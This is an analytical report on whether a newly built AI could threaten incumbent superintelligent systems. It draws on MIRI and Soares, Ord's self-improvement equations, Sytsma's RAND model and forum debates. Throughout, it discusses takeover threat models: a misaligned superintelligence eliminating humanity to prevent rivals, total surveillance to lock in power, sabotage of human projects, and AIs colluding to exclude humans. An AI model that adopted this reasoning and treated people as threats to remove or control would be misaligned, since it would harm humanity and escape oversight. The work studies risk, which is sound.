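# Could a new AI built by humans threaten superintelligent AI systems already in place?

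## What is being asked, and who raised it?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at almost every kind of mental work. Several large companies are trying to build one, and most writing about the danger is about whether the makers of the first one could control it, and what would happen to people if they could not. The narrower question here is whether, once such systems exist and hold most of the power, a new AI could endanger them. Humans built the existing systems, so they might build another, and it might have different goals.

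If a new AI built by humans could threaten superintelligent systems already in place, those systems would have a reason to limit what humans may build, or to remove humans altogether, even if they had no other conflict with humans. Otherwise, their treatment of humans would depend on other things, such as what the systems value and whether they gain anything from trade with people.

### Superintelligence, incumbents and newcomers

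The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 work, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), describes a mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) counts only economically relevant tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, uses a stricter definition in *The Problem* (2025), where the term means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones.

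All these definitions compare the machine with people, so two systems could both qualify as superintelligent and still differ greatly in ability. MIRI suggests picturing, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. One week of their work equals ten thousand weeks of ours, or nearly two hundred years. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Even so, a second superintelligence that had only just passed the human level might face a predecessor that had already done the equivalent of centuries of research.

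In this report, an incumbent is a superintelligent system, or a group of them, that already holds most of the computing power, resources and technical knowledge. A newcomer is an AI system that humans build after the incumbents are established and without their help. An AI that an incumbent designs for human clients doesn't count as a newcomer, because it is really a product of the incumbent's own research. A newcomer need not be superintelligent when it starts, or obey the people who made it. In MIRI's view, nobody who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's would control the result. A newcomer could therefore be dangerous to both the incumbents and its makers.

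Recursive self-improvement makes a late start look less hopeless. In this process, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. People can redesign and update software far more quickly than evolution can alter a brain, so each gain could bring the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and other members of MIRI's governance team write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A human project could in principle use the loop to improve its AI very fast, but the existing superintelligent systems would have been using it since before the project began, and with more hardware.

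### Why humans might still be able to build AI

The question presupposes that humans survive the arrival of superintelligence with some freedom of action. MIRI's researchers doubt this, because they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding. Humans could then no longer build a new AI, although the possibility that they would build one might have contributed to their extinction.

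In other outcomes, humans survive, because the existing superintelligent systems might value human life or find humans useful enough to keep. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a version of the second outcome even though it assumes a superintelligence that is stronger than humans, acquisitive and misaligned (its goals are not the ones its makers intended). If the system is patient enough, it takes only part of what humans produce, since taking without restraint would shrink its own future income. People would then go on working and, unless something prevented it, could build new AI.

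To build a new AI, people would need specialised chips and algorithms, the procedures by which a system learns. Scher and colleagues describe current AI development as driven by large numbers of these chips and by improvements in algorithms. After a superintelligence appeared, chips in human hands would still run, and engineers would still know how to train a model. In 2025, sixteen H100s, a standard AI chip at the time, cost about $500,000, and work at the frontier took thousands of them. But reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation as algorithms and data improve, so a stock of chips too small for some purpose one year may be enough a few years later.

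The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose illustrates how much effort it would take to stop humans from building such an AI. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B already exceed by factors of about four and five, respectively. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would require approval and monitoring. Intelligence agencies would trace existing chips, and inspectors would monitor their use. The law would also forbid some kinds of research, because better algorithms could otherwise defeat the limit on computation. The treaty is designed for governments restraining other humans. Superintelligent AI systems would presumably be better at this, but they would still have to do it, or do something harsher, because humans remain able to build AI by default.

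### The exchange of 2023

Nate Soares of MIRI gave the best-known version of this worry in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. The post explains why an AI that was completely indifferent to living things would destroy them. Soares's main answer is that the AI could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun for its own ends. He then adds a second reason, which he thinks would be enough on its own.

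Soares argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence can build another if left unchecked. People alone might stand no chance against the first, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a problem" for it. The first AI could build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever humans come up with next, or it could monitor them closely enough to catch every attempt while they did their best to defeat the monitoring. Soares expects that killing them would be easier than either.

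He did not present any of this as new, and MIRI has continued to make the argument. *The Problem* lists competition for control among the reasons a misaligned superintelligence would act against humans, who could threaten it by building a second one with different goals. It says the system will probably get rid of all rivals permanently if it has an easy way to do so. The next reason on the list covers a superintelligence "too powerful to view humans as threats", so MIRI's case for extinction does not depend on this one. Scher and colleagues briefly mention the same motive as their example of why AIs might deliberately wipe out humanity. Neither passage explains how a system that starts later, with fewer resources, could threaten the existing one.

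A commenter under Soares's post disputed this point, arguing that a superintelligence is much more capable than humanity of building the next one. This is the whole idea behind "foom", the forum's slang for explosive self-improvement. While humans work on their second system, the first is producing its own successors. In the commenter's view, its real difficulty is making sure those successors share its goals, a problem the commenter calls "self-alignment". Humans would be unlikely to compete "without tight alliances with already existing superintelligent AIs". The commenter made an exception for the transition period, when AI systems are not yet fully dominant. On this reading, Soares used a danger specific to the transition to predict how a superintelligence would behave after it.

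Another participant objected that an AI that needs to align its own successors could still face a threat from a human project. The commenter agreed that both could be problems, but only if AI progress soon reaches a limit. The forum already had a "low ceiling conjecture", according to which AI stalls at or near human level. The commenter's modified version sets the limit somewhat higher. AI quickly passes human level and becomes superintelligent, then cannot improve much further in the near term. The incumbent AI could not keep extending its lead, so later systems from human laboratories might be a problem for it.

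Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagreed with much of the post, made a similar distinction between early and late systems. He wrote in the same thread that weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover because they had no other way to be sure humans were not a threat. He thought very powerful systems would need negligible resources to guard against humans.

The commenter has the stronger case on who would win a race to build better AI. Soares gives no reason to think that humans would out-build a superintelligence, and the incumbent has clear advantages in hardware and research skill. But he claimed only that humans' next system could be "a problem", and a system that loses the race can still do damage along the way. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because "a problem" can mean several different dangers.

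### Four meanings of "threat"

The most demanding possibility is overtaking, in which the newcomer becomes more capable than every incumbent and could then dictate terms. To overtake them, it must either improve faster than the incumbents for long enough to close the whole gap, or find a route to higher ability that they have missed. The commenter's reply applies directly here. Recursive self-improvement alone does not answer that reply, because if the incumbents can also improve themselves, the newcomer gains an edge only if the process works better for it than for them.

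A newcomer might instead roughly match the incumbents' intelligence. This could happen if the incumbents had stopped improving, either because they had reached a limit or because they chose to stop. The newcomer could still have much less power if it ran on a small fraction of their hardware. Even so, the incumbents would be dealing with an intellectual equal, and might have to bargain where they could previously give orders.

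A new AI would not need to catch up with the incumbents to do serious damage. The threat in this sense depends on how much it could destroy, disable or corrupt before they stopped it. Soares's remark about making infrastructure robust fits this meaning best, since a system that expects to win any long contest may still have to build defences against a short attack. The commenter's argument about successors has little bearing on this kind of threat. Better successors would help an incumbent defend itself, but whether they would make it safe depends on how hard it is to defend against a weaker attacker.

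Finally, a new AI might shift the balance of power among several existing ones. Soares writes throughout of "the AI", and one reader pointed out that this assumes a single system in charge of the world, which the reader thought unlikely. Others doubted that the number of AIs made much difference to humans, because several AIs could agree to divide the available resources and leave humanity out of the negotiations. One participant compared this to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another but still subjugated other peoples. A sceptic answered that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons, and that it is unclear why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans.

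Small differences matter more if the incumbents stay divided. Christiano observed that developing a couple of days faster gains little for a society of AIs as a whole, but could win one contender a much larger share of the total. A newcomer weaker than every incumbent might still be worth recruiting as an ally, or destroying before a rival recruited it. The commenter's exception for "tight alliances" allows for this possibility.

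### The facts that decide it

A newcomer's distance behind the leader can be measured in time or in capability. The lead in time is how long the newcomer needs to reach the leader's current level. The lead in capability is the difference or ratio between their abilities at one moment. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of an AI's ability doubles every year. A newcomer twelve months behind then has half the leader's ability. If the measure doubles every month, the same newcomer has less than one four-thousandth. When development is fast, a delay that would otherwise be a minor problem could therefore be impossible to overcome.

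A new AI can catch up with existing systems only if it improves at a faster rate than they do. If both double their abilities in the same time, the ratio between them stays the same, however impressive the new AI's progress looks to its builders. It could improve faster because the existing systems have slowed down, because it can copy what they had to discover, or because its design is better.

The more likely the incumbents are to detect a new AI project, the less time it has to develop. A project that needs five years to become dangerous poses little threat if the incumbents reliably find it within the first year. Soares assumes that surveillance would be troublesome because clever people would work to evade it. Scher and colleagues describe frontier development that uses thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which would be difficult to hide from a capable observer. But as algorithms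 improve, a project needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide.

How well a lead protects the existing superintelligent systems depends on how much harm a weaker system can do. If a system far behind them can do no serious harm, a large and stable lead keeps them safe, and they could leave human projects alone until one came close. If it can do grave harm from far behind, the lead protects them much less, and they would have to find the project early or build defences that hold against it.

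## Why might systems already far ahead stay ahead?

The case for the incumbents begins with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that an actor has this advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

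Even a weapon that no rival has may not be enough to dominate the world. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by bombing Soviet cities before anyone else had atomic weapons. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

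*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that there may be no level of AI ability that gives its owner power over everyone one step below. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The paper uses this to argue that a country gains less than it expects from winning a close race. Incumbents facing a new human project, however, would start with the wide lead that a racing country struggles to gain.

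### The incumbents' advantages

The most obvious advantage is computing power. AI developers use it to train systems, test ideas and run finished systems, so an incumbent with a thousand times a newcomer's hardware could try many more designs and run many more copies. It could also make more hardware. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an expectation that if chips or energy hold research back, AI will speed up the design and production of better chips.

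In the same survey of expert opinion, Amadori and colleagues describe the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. They trace it through the writings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. Once AI does all AI research, progress depends on how good the AI systems doing it are. The leader has the best systems, so on this view its lead can only grow. Whether it would grow depends on how quickly research gets harder as it advances.

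Bostrom also expected AI projects to grow more efficiently than human ones. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets out Bostrom's reasoning. As a human organisation grows, more of its members pursue their own interests, and messages take longer to pass through management. An AI whose parts all share one goal would avoid most of this waste. Wu accepts that such an AI would never suffer betrayal from within, but this seems too strong given the problem of self-alignment.

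Income is another advantage, because incumbents can reinvest it. Tom Davidson examines this effect for countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Economies that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes, but Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this. Output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded. The larger of two separate economies would then grow faster than the smaller one, until it produced more than 99% of their combined output.

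Trade makes it harder for a leading economy to stay ahead. Smaller economies that trade with one another grow like a single large one, so the leader needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark with a lead in AI. AI systems that already held most of the world's resources would start above it.

Davidson finds it fairly convincing to object that technology would spread, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover. A leading country would struggle to stop them because its companies would compete to sell their technology abroad, and most of the factories and workers they need are in other countries. Davidson concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the spread. A single incumbent AI might manage this more easily than a government, since it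 would have no private companies to restrain. But several rival incumbents might compete for human customers and leak knowledge much as companies do.

A LessWrong reader, commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human researchers, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could take a job among the AIs. The reader was also fairly confident that a project deep into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress how easily rivals can steal or copy an AI company's model, but much of that weakness comes from human staff and present-day security.

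Copying could even favour the incumbents. If people discovered a better way to train AI and the incumbents found out, the incumbents could use it on far more hardware than its inventors have and put far more researchers to work on improving it. The discovery would help the newcomer overtake them only if it stayed secret or the incumbents were slow to adopt it. According to Wu's summary, Bostrom noted that a rival who learns of a superior approach still needs time to switch to it. He meant this as a reason why followers fail to catch a leader, but an incumbent with an enormous investment in an older design would also face this delay.

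Systems already in place would also learn from use. A system that runs factories, laboratories and power grids meets problems that no test would have revealed, and its makers can train the next version on the results. A newcomer running on a small cluster of hidden chips would get very little of this experience.

Finally, incumbents could prepare their defences before any newcomer existed. Sebastian Hagen, a participant in Grace's reading group, imagined a dominant AI that lets human development continue and blocks only existential catastrophes. If people secretly built a dangerous AI, the dominant AI could sabotage the project or contain the result. Hagen thought that with a large enough head start in hardware, it could safely wait until after the new AI's release. It would not need to attack humans, because interfering with the new AI's hardware would be enough.

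Wu doubts that this kind of preparation is enough. A leader can't disable competitors it doesn't know about, and a competitor needs only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate. Wu also thinks the leader might hit a bottleneck while others catch up. Most of these doubts apply more to a leader with a short lead than to one that controls most of the world's chips, though the possibility of an unknown competitor doesn't depend on the size of the lead in the same way.

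### A model of a lead that feeds itself

Most of these arguments are informal, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts several of them into equations. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research institute RAND, examines when an early lead in AI fades and when it turns into lasting economic dominance. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do restores the balance in time to matter.

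The model tracks the gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in production. The hardware gap, *h*, measures how much more the leader has of the chips, data centres and energy that limit how much AI each side can run. Some versions add a gap in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two economies are equal on that measure.

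When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations govern the contest:

yearly change in *x* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*

The term λ<sub>x</sub> is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If it is negative, knowledge spreads to the follower and the gap tends to close. At −0.14, for example, a fourfold advantage would shrink to twofold in about five years if nothing else intervened. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap widens by itself. Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion. The equivalent term for the deployment gap, λ<sub>z</sub>, is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader eventually runs out of places to use it. The term β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology leads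 to wider deployment.

A lead can grow even when λ<sub>x</sub> is negative. This happens if

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

or, in words, if learning times deployment feedback exceeds diffusion times saturation. To see why, follow a technology gap of one unit around the loop. By itself it can sustain a deployment gap of ρ divided by the size of λ<sub>z</sub>. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ divided by λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>. If the result is more than one unit, the gap comes back larger than it started, and it keeps growing with each turn of the loop.

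Sytsma illustrates this with a scenario called the development flywheel. Diffusion and saturation are both fast, at −0.2, so their product is 0.04. Learning and deployment feedback are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81, and the lead grows strongly. In another scenario, the scaling wall, the first product is 0.0625 and the second is 0.005, and the economies return to parity.

Scarce hardware slows the leader, because it can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run, but this doesn't always help the follower. A richer leader can buy more hardware, run more AI on it, learn more and become richer still. If μ is the share of an income advantage that turns into hardware growth and λ<sub>h</sub> is the rate at which a hardware gap closes, the lead grows when βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ). Sytsma calls this a moat, because a follower with less income cannot buy enough hardware to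 catch up.

### What the simulations can and cannot tell

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years. The early lead eventually faded, or converged, in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the head start's length and how fast capital adjusted. The rest diverged, though often not by much. In divergent runs that stayed below a hundredfold income gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

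The gap reached a hundredfold within the twenty years in 2,024 runs, a little over half of the total. In 1,942 of these, or 96%, λ<sub>x</sub> was positive, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. The hardware moat accounted for another 80, and the development flywheel alone for two. Sytsma explains that the flywheel soon runs short of hardware, after which reinvestment becomes the main source of growth.

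These figures depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they don't mean that a lead has an 80% chance of lasting in the real world. The draws for λ<sub>x</sub> were spread evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of them were positive. Any positive value guarantees divergence in this model, because multiplying it by a negative λ<sub>z</sub> in the first inequality gives a negative number, which βρ always exceeds. With a range from −0.50 to 0.30, only 37.5% of draws would have been positive.

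Sytsma based the lower end of the range on studies of how fast the value of past research decays, and the upper end on an estimate of how much automated research might speed up AI software. The upper end also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Both fractions are largely guesses, and nothing suggests that all values in the range are equally likely.

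Separating the runs by the sign of λ<sub>x</sub> is more informative. The group sizes below are what an even draw would give on average.

| Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | Expected runs | Runs with a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (AI progress feeds on itself) | 2,500 | 1,942 | about 78% |
| Negative (knowledge spreads to the follower) | 1,500 | 82 | about 5% |

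All the convergent runs must come from the negative group, and they make up 53% to 63% of it. So in this model, when knowledge spreads faster than it compounds, a lead usually fades and extreme dominance is rare. The result depends mostly on one number that nobody has measured for superintelligent systems.

### From two economies to incumbents and humans

Sytsma modelled two economies, each with its own people, capital and AI, that are equal except that one has a head start. Incumbent AI systems and a human project would be far from equal in other ways too. The model also assumes that people keep control of their AI and that progress is smooth, so it leaves out sudden breakthroughs, which are one of a newcomer's best hopes. Its rates of diffusion come from the history of smartphones, factories and ordinary research, and may be far off for superintelligent systems that guard their knowledge.

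Some of the reasoning still applies when incumbents have a vast lead. In the simulations with fast-adjusting capital, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, but the share that converged stayed near 20%. A larger lead made the gap more extreme, but the feedbacks determined whether it grew or shrank. Incumbents could therefore, in principle, still lose a vast lead if knowledge reached newcomers faster than the incumbents produced new knowledge. Their hardware advantage probably also carries over and would be stronger here, because a human project might have few chips and little income of its own.

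Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package of restrictions on the leader's hardware and research prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only about 12% of cases with it. Humans would be trying to restrain systems whose lead was already far more than fivefold.

The incumbents don't need their lead to grow, since a constant lead would keep newcomers from overtaking them. But a lead in income is a poor measure of safety from attack. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce others and need not be permanent.

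### How long dominance could last

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI at roughly human level would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument does not require superintelligence. They say explicitly that they are claiming this would be feasible, not predicting that it will happen.

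Past regimes fell when rulers died and their successors had other ideas, when armies changed sides, or when foreign powers invaded. The argument is that AI systems could avoid these threats. They need not age, so they might not need successors. If they also did all the work on which the regime depended, no human army or civil service could bring it down by withdrawing support. Except possibly for aliens, a regime that covered the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

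The institution's goals could survive because they would be digital. The chance that random damage alters most copies of the same data falls exponentially with the number of copies, and keeping copies in many places would protect them against local disasters. AI systems might still change their goals as they learned about the world, so the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier version, or have many copies with different experiences decide important questions by majority vote. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about preserving information and defending against outsiders solid. They are less sure that AI systems would hold the intended goals in the first place and keep them.

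For the defence against outsiders, the authors assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, much like the incumbents. It could make enough loyal AI systems for one to watch each person all the time. In 2022, eight A100 chips, which together may have matched the computing power of a human brain, rented for about $10 an hour, and the authors expected the cost to fall. They think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable power, or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

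This argument offers an incumbent only limited reassurance, because the institution lasts by watching potential rivals and stopping them, and it needs its lead to do this. Watching also works less well against a more capable AI, because the watchers may not understand what it is doing. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI technology, possibly by prohibiting all superior forms of AI. They also consider an institution that deliberately uses less capable AI because that AI's goals are more stable. To remain secure, it might have to hold everyone else's technology to the same level.

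## Does recursive self-improvement help the follower or the leader?

Whether recursive self-improvement closes a gap or widens it depends on how much a better AI speeds up the next round of research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

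Here *A* measures the AI's capability, *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When *r* is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one, and capability rises in a straight line. When *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability in the equation reaches infinity at a particular date, called a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real AI to get that far. The equation would stop fitting before then, but it might still describe a very large increase in capability.

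Ord also shows where *r* could come from. In a standard economic model, research speeds up as the number of researchers grows, though less than proportionally because they duplicate one another's work. It slows down as the easy discoveries run out. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on how much computing power there is and how efficiently the AI uses it. With *A* as that efficiency,

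*r* = 1 + *p* − *d*

where *p* is the exponent on the number of researchers, at most 1, and *d* measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive if *p* is larger than *d*. Strictly speaking, this is an explosion in efficiency. Since AI could also become more intelligent along the way, Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Two systems on the same curve

Suppose a newcomer starts one year after the leader, from the same initial capability and with the same *k* and *r*. The rate of improvement depends on current capability, not the date, so the newcomer repeats the leader's path one year later. The leader stays one year ahead whatever *r* is, but its lead in capability can change greatly.

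With *r* = 2, the solution of the equation is

*A*(*t*) = *A*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kA*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *A*<sub>0</sub> is the starting capability. Let *k* times *A*<sub>0</sub> be 0.1 per year, so that each system begins by improving at 10% a year. The leader's curve then reaches infinity at year 10 and the newcomer's at year 11. In year *t*, the leader is ahead by a factor of (11 − *t*)/(10 − *t*).

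| Years since the leader started | Leader's capability | Newcomer's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

The newcomer's builders would see it improve faster and faster throughout this period, even as it fell further behind. With *r* = 1 and the same starting rate, the ratio would stay at about 1.1. With *r* = 0, it would fall from 1.1 towards 1.

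An *r* of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple, but Ord's economic formula can't produce a value that high, because *p* is at most 1 and *d* is above zero. A lower value delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. With *r* = 1.25 and the same starting rate, the leader's singularity comes at year 40 instead of year 10. One year before it, the leader is 16 times as capable as the newcomer, compared with twice in the first example. This is why Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

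The gap between the leader and the follower can look large or small depending on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so the same history of chess programs looks like steady progress in Elo and exponential progress in strength. An elevenfold lead on one scale could be a modest difference on another, and neither figure is enough to predict how a conflict between the two systems would go. The lead in time doesn't depend on the scale, because a system that needs a year to reach the leader's present level needs a year however capability is measured.

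### How long one round of improvement takes

In the equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that earlier models have neglected it.

Ord uses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why the length of each round of self-improvement matters. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so the next doubling takes them half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. This singularity occurs only because the rounds keep getting shorter. If every round took at least a week, only finitely many could happen before any given date, and capability would stay finite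 however much each round added, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on the generation time. Some loops can take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), but their gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades. AI could shorten each of these loops, but probably not to zero.

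Ord finds it plausible that AI capability would first grow exponentially at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. If a newcomer followed the same path one year behind, the leader would be twice as capable as the newcomer while capability doubled every year. That ratio would climb to about four thousand once capability doubled every month, and stay there until the leader began to level off, when it would fall.

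A newcomer could also improve faster than the leader if its generation time is shorter. Suppose the leader needs a year to build each new version, which is four times as capable as the last, while the newcomer needs three months to build one that is twice as capable. After a year, the leader has improved fourfold and the newcomer sixteenfold. A small system might well be quicker to retrain than a giant one that runs the world's factories. But the incumbents could run small, quick research projects too, so the newcomer would have this advantage only if they didn't, or if their projects worked less well.

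### With a thousandth of the computing power

A human project would probably have a different *k* from the incumbents, because *k* depends on computing power. In Ord's version of the economic model, the rate of improvement is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent *p*. Nobody knows the right value of *p* for superintelligent researchers. If *p* is 0.5, a newcomer with a thousandth of the incumbents' computing power moves along the same curve about 32 times more slowly (32 is roughly the square root of 1,000).

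The lead in time is then no longer constant. Even if both started at the same time and level, after one year the newcomer would need about 31 more years to reach the level the leader has already reached. In the example with *r* = 2, the leader's climb takes 10 years and the newcomer's takes 316.

The newcomer is better off when the incumbents gain less from extra researchers. If *p* were 1, a newcomer with a thousandth of the incumbents' computing power would progress a thousand times more slowly. If *p* were 0.3, because large numbers of AI researchers mostly repeated one another's work, it would progress only about eight times more slowly. But a low *p* also lowers *r*, which makes explosive growth less likely for the newcomer as well.

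### A ceiling on quality but not on quantity

The equations support the low-ceiling argument from the 2023 exchange with Soares. Suppose both systems approach the same ceiling and the leader has reached 99% of it. A newcomer one year behind will reach 99% a year later, when the leader can be at most about 1% more capable, even if it was thousands of times as capable during that year.

Having less computing power delays a newcomer's approach to the ceiling but doesn't prevent it. If the leader took ten years to get close, a newcomer moving 32 times more slowly would need more than three centuries. If the leader took three months, the newcomer would need about eight years. A newcomer therefore does best if the intelligence explosion is very fast and soon over.

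The outcome also depends on what limits an intelligence explosion. Ord lists several possibilities, from the limits of intelligence itself to those of a particular kind of chip or algorithm, or of the available training data. An explosion could also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that began it. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, so a newcomer of a different kind might get past the point where the incumbents stopped. But if intelligence depends on the resources available, the incumbents' ceiling is higher because they have more chips and energy.

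Even with a shared ceiling, the newcomer would catch up with the incumbents only in quality. If one copy of the newcomer were as clever as one copy of an incumbent, incumbents with a thousand times the hardware could still run a thousand times as many copies. The extra copies might discover nothing new about AI, but they could guard networks, search for hidden projects and build more hardware.

Tom Davidson makes a similar point in the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest. A country far ahead in technology eventually reaches the limits of what technology can do, and the others catch up. But if it has already claimed the resources of the solar system, it keeps a permanent advantage. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on Earth, so incumbent AI systems that controlled the rest would stay far more powerful than an equally intelligent newcomer confined to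 Earth.

### What happens when ideas spread

In all these examples, each system discovers everything for itself. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at first underestimated how much shared ideas matter, then corrected the mistake. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial age could have conquered them, so in this faster future a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. He thought a leading AI project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones.

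In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if its rivals gain 100 ideas a year. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

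He compares the two cases to cars on the ramp to a motorway. If two identical cars enter three seconds apart and accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This matches the case where the newcomer follows the same curve as the leader and they share no ideas. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind provided most of both cars' acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

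The correction helps a newcomer only if incumbents share much of what they know. Superintelligent systems would do nearly all the important research and might publish none of it.

Davidson gives reasons to expect a good deal of sharing anyway. His argument that the larger economy outgrows the rest uses the equation with *r* = 2 and replaces capability with economic output. On that curve, a larger economy is further ahead in time, so with the numbers in the table, an economy 11% larger than another is one year ahead of it. But followers can copy, and they may need very few clues. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance improved with more thinking. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI can also train their own models on its output, and anyone who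 buys a robot can take it apart.

Technology also has to be present where it is used. A superintelligence that wanted to use German factories would have to explain to the people there how to build its machines, so the machines and much of the knowledge would end up in Germany. Incumbents that still depended on human labour would have to share their knowledge in the same way, but once they had enough robots of their own, they could keep their methods secret.

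Kokotajlo answered part of this objection in 2019. Research might become 100 times faster, but leaks and spying depend on people, who would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If incumbent AI systems made a century of ordinary progress in a year, humans who spent that year copying one would end up with a system effectively a hundred years out of date.

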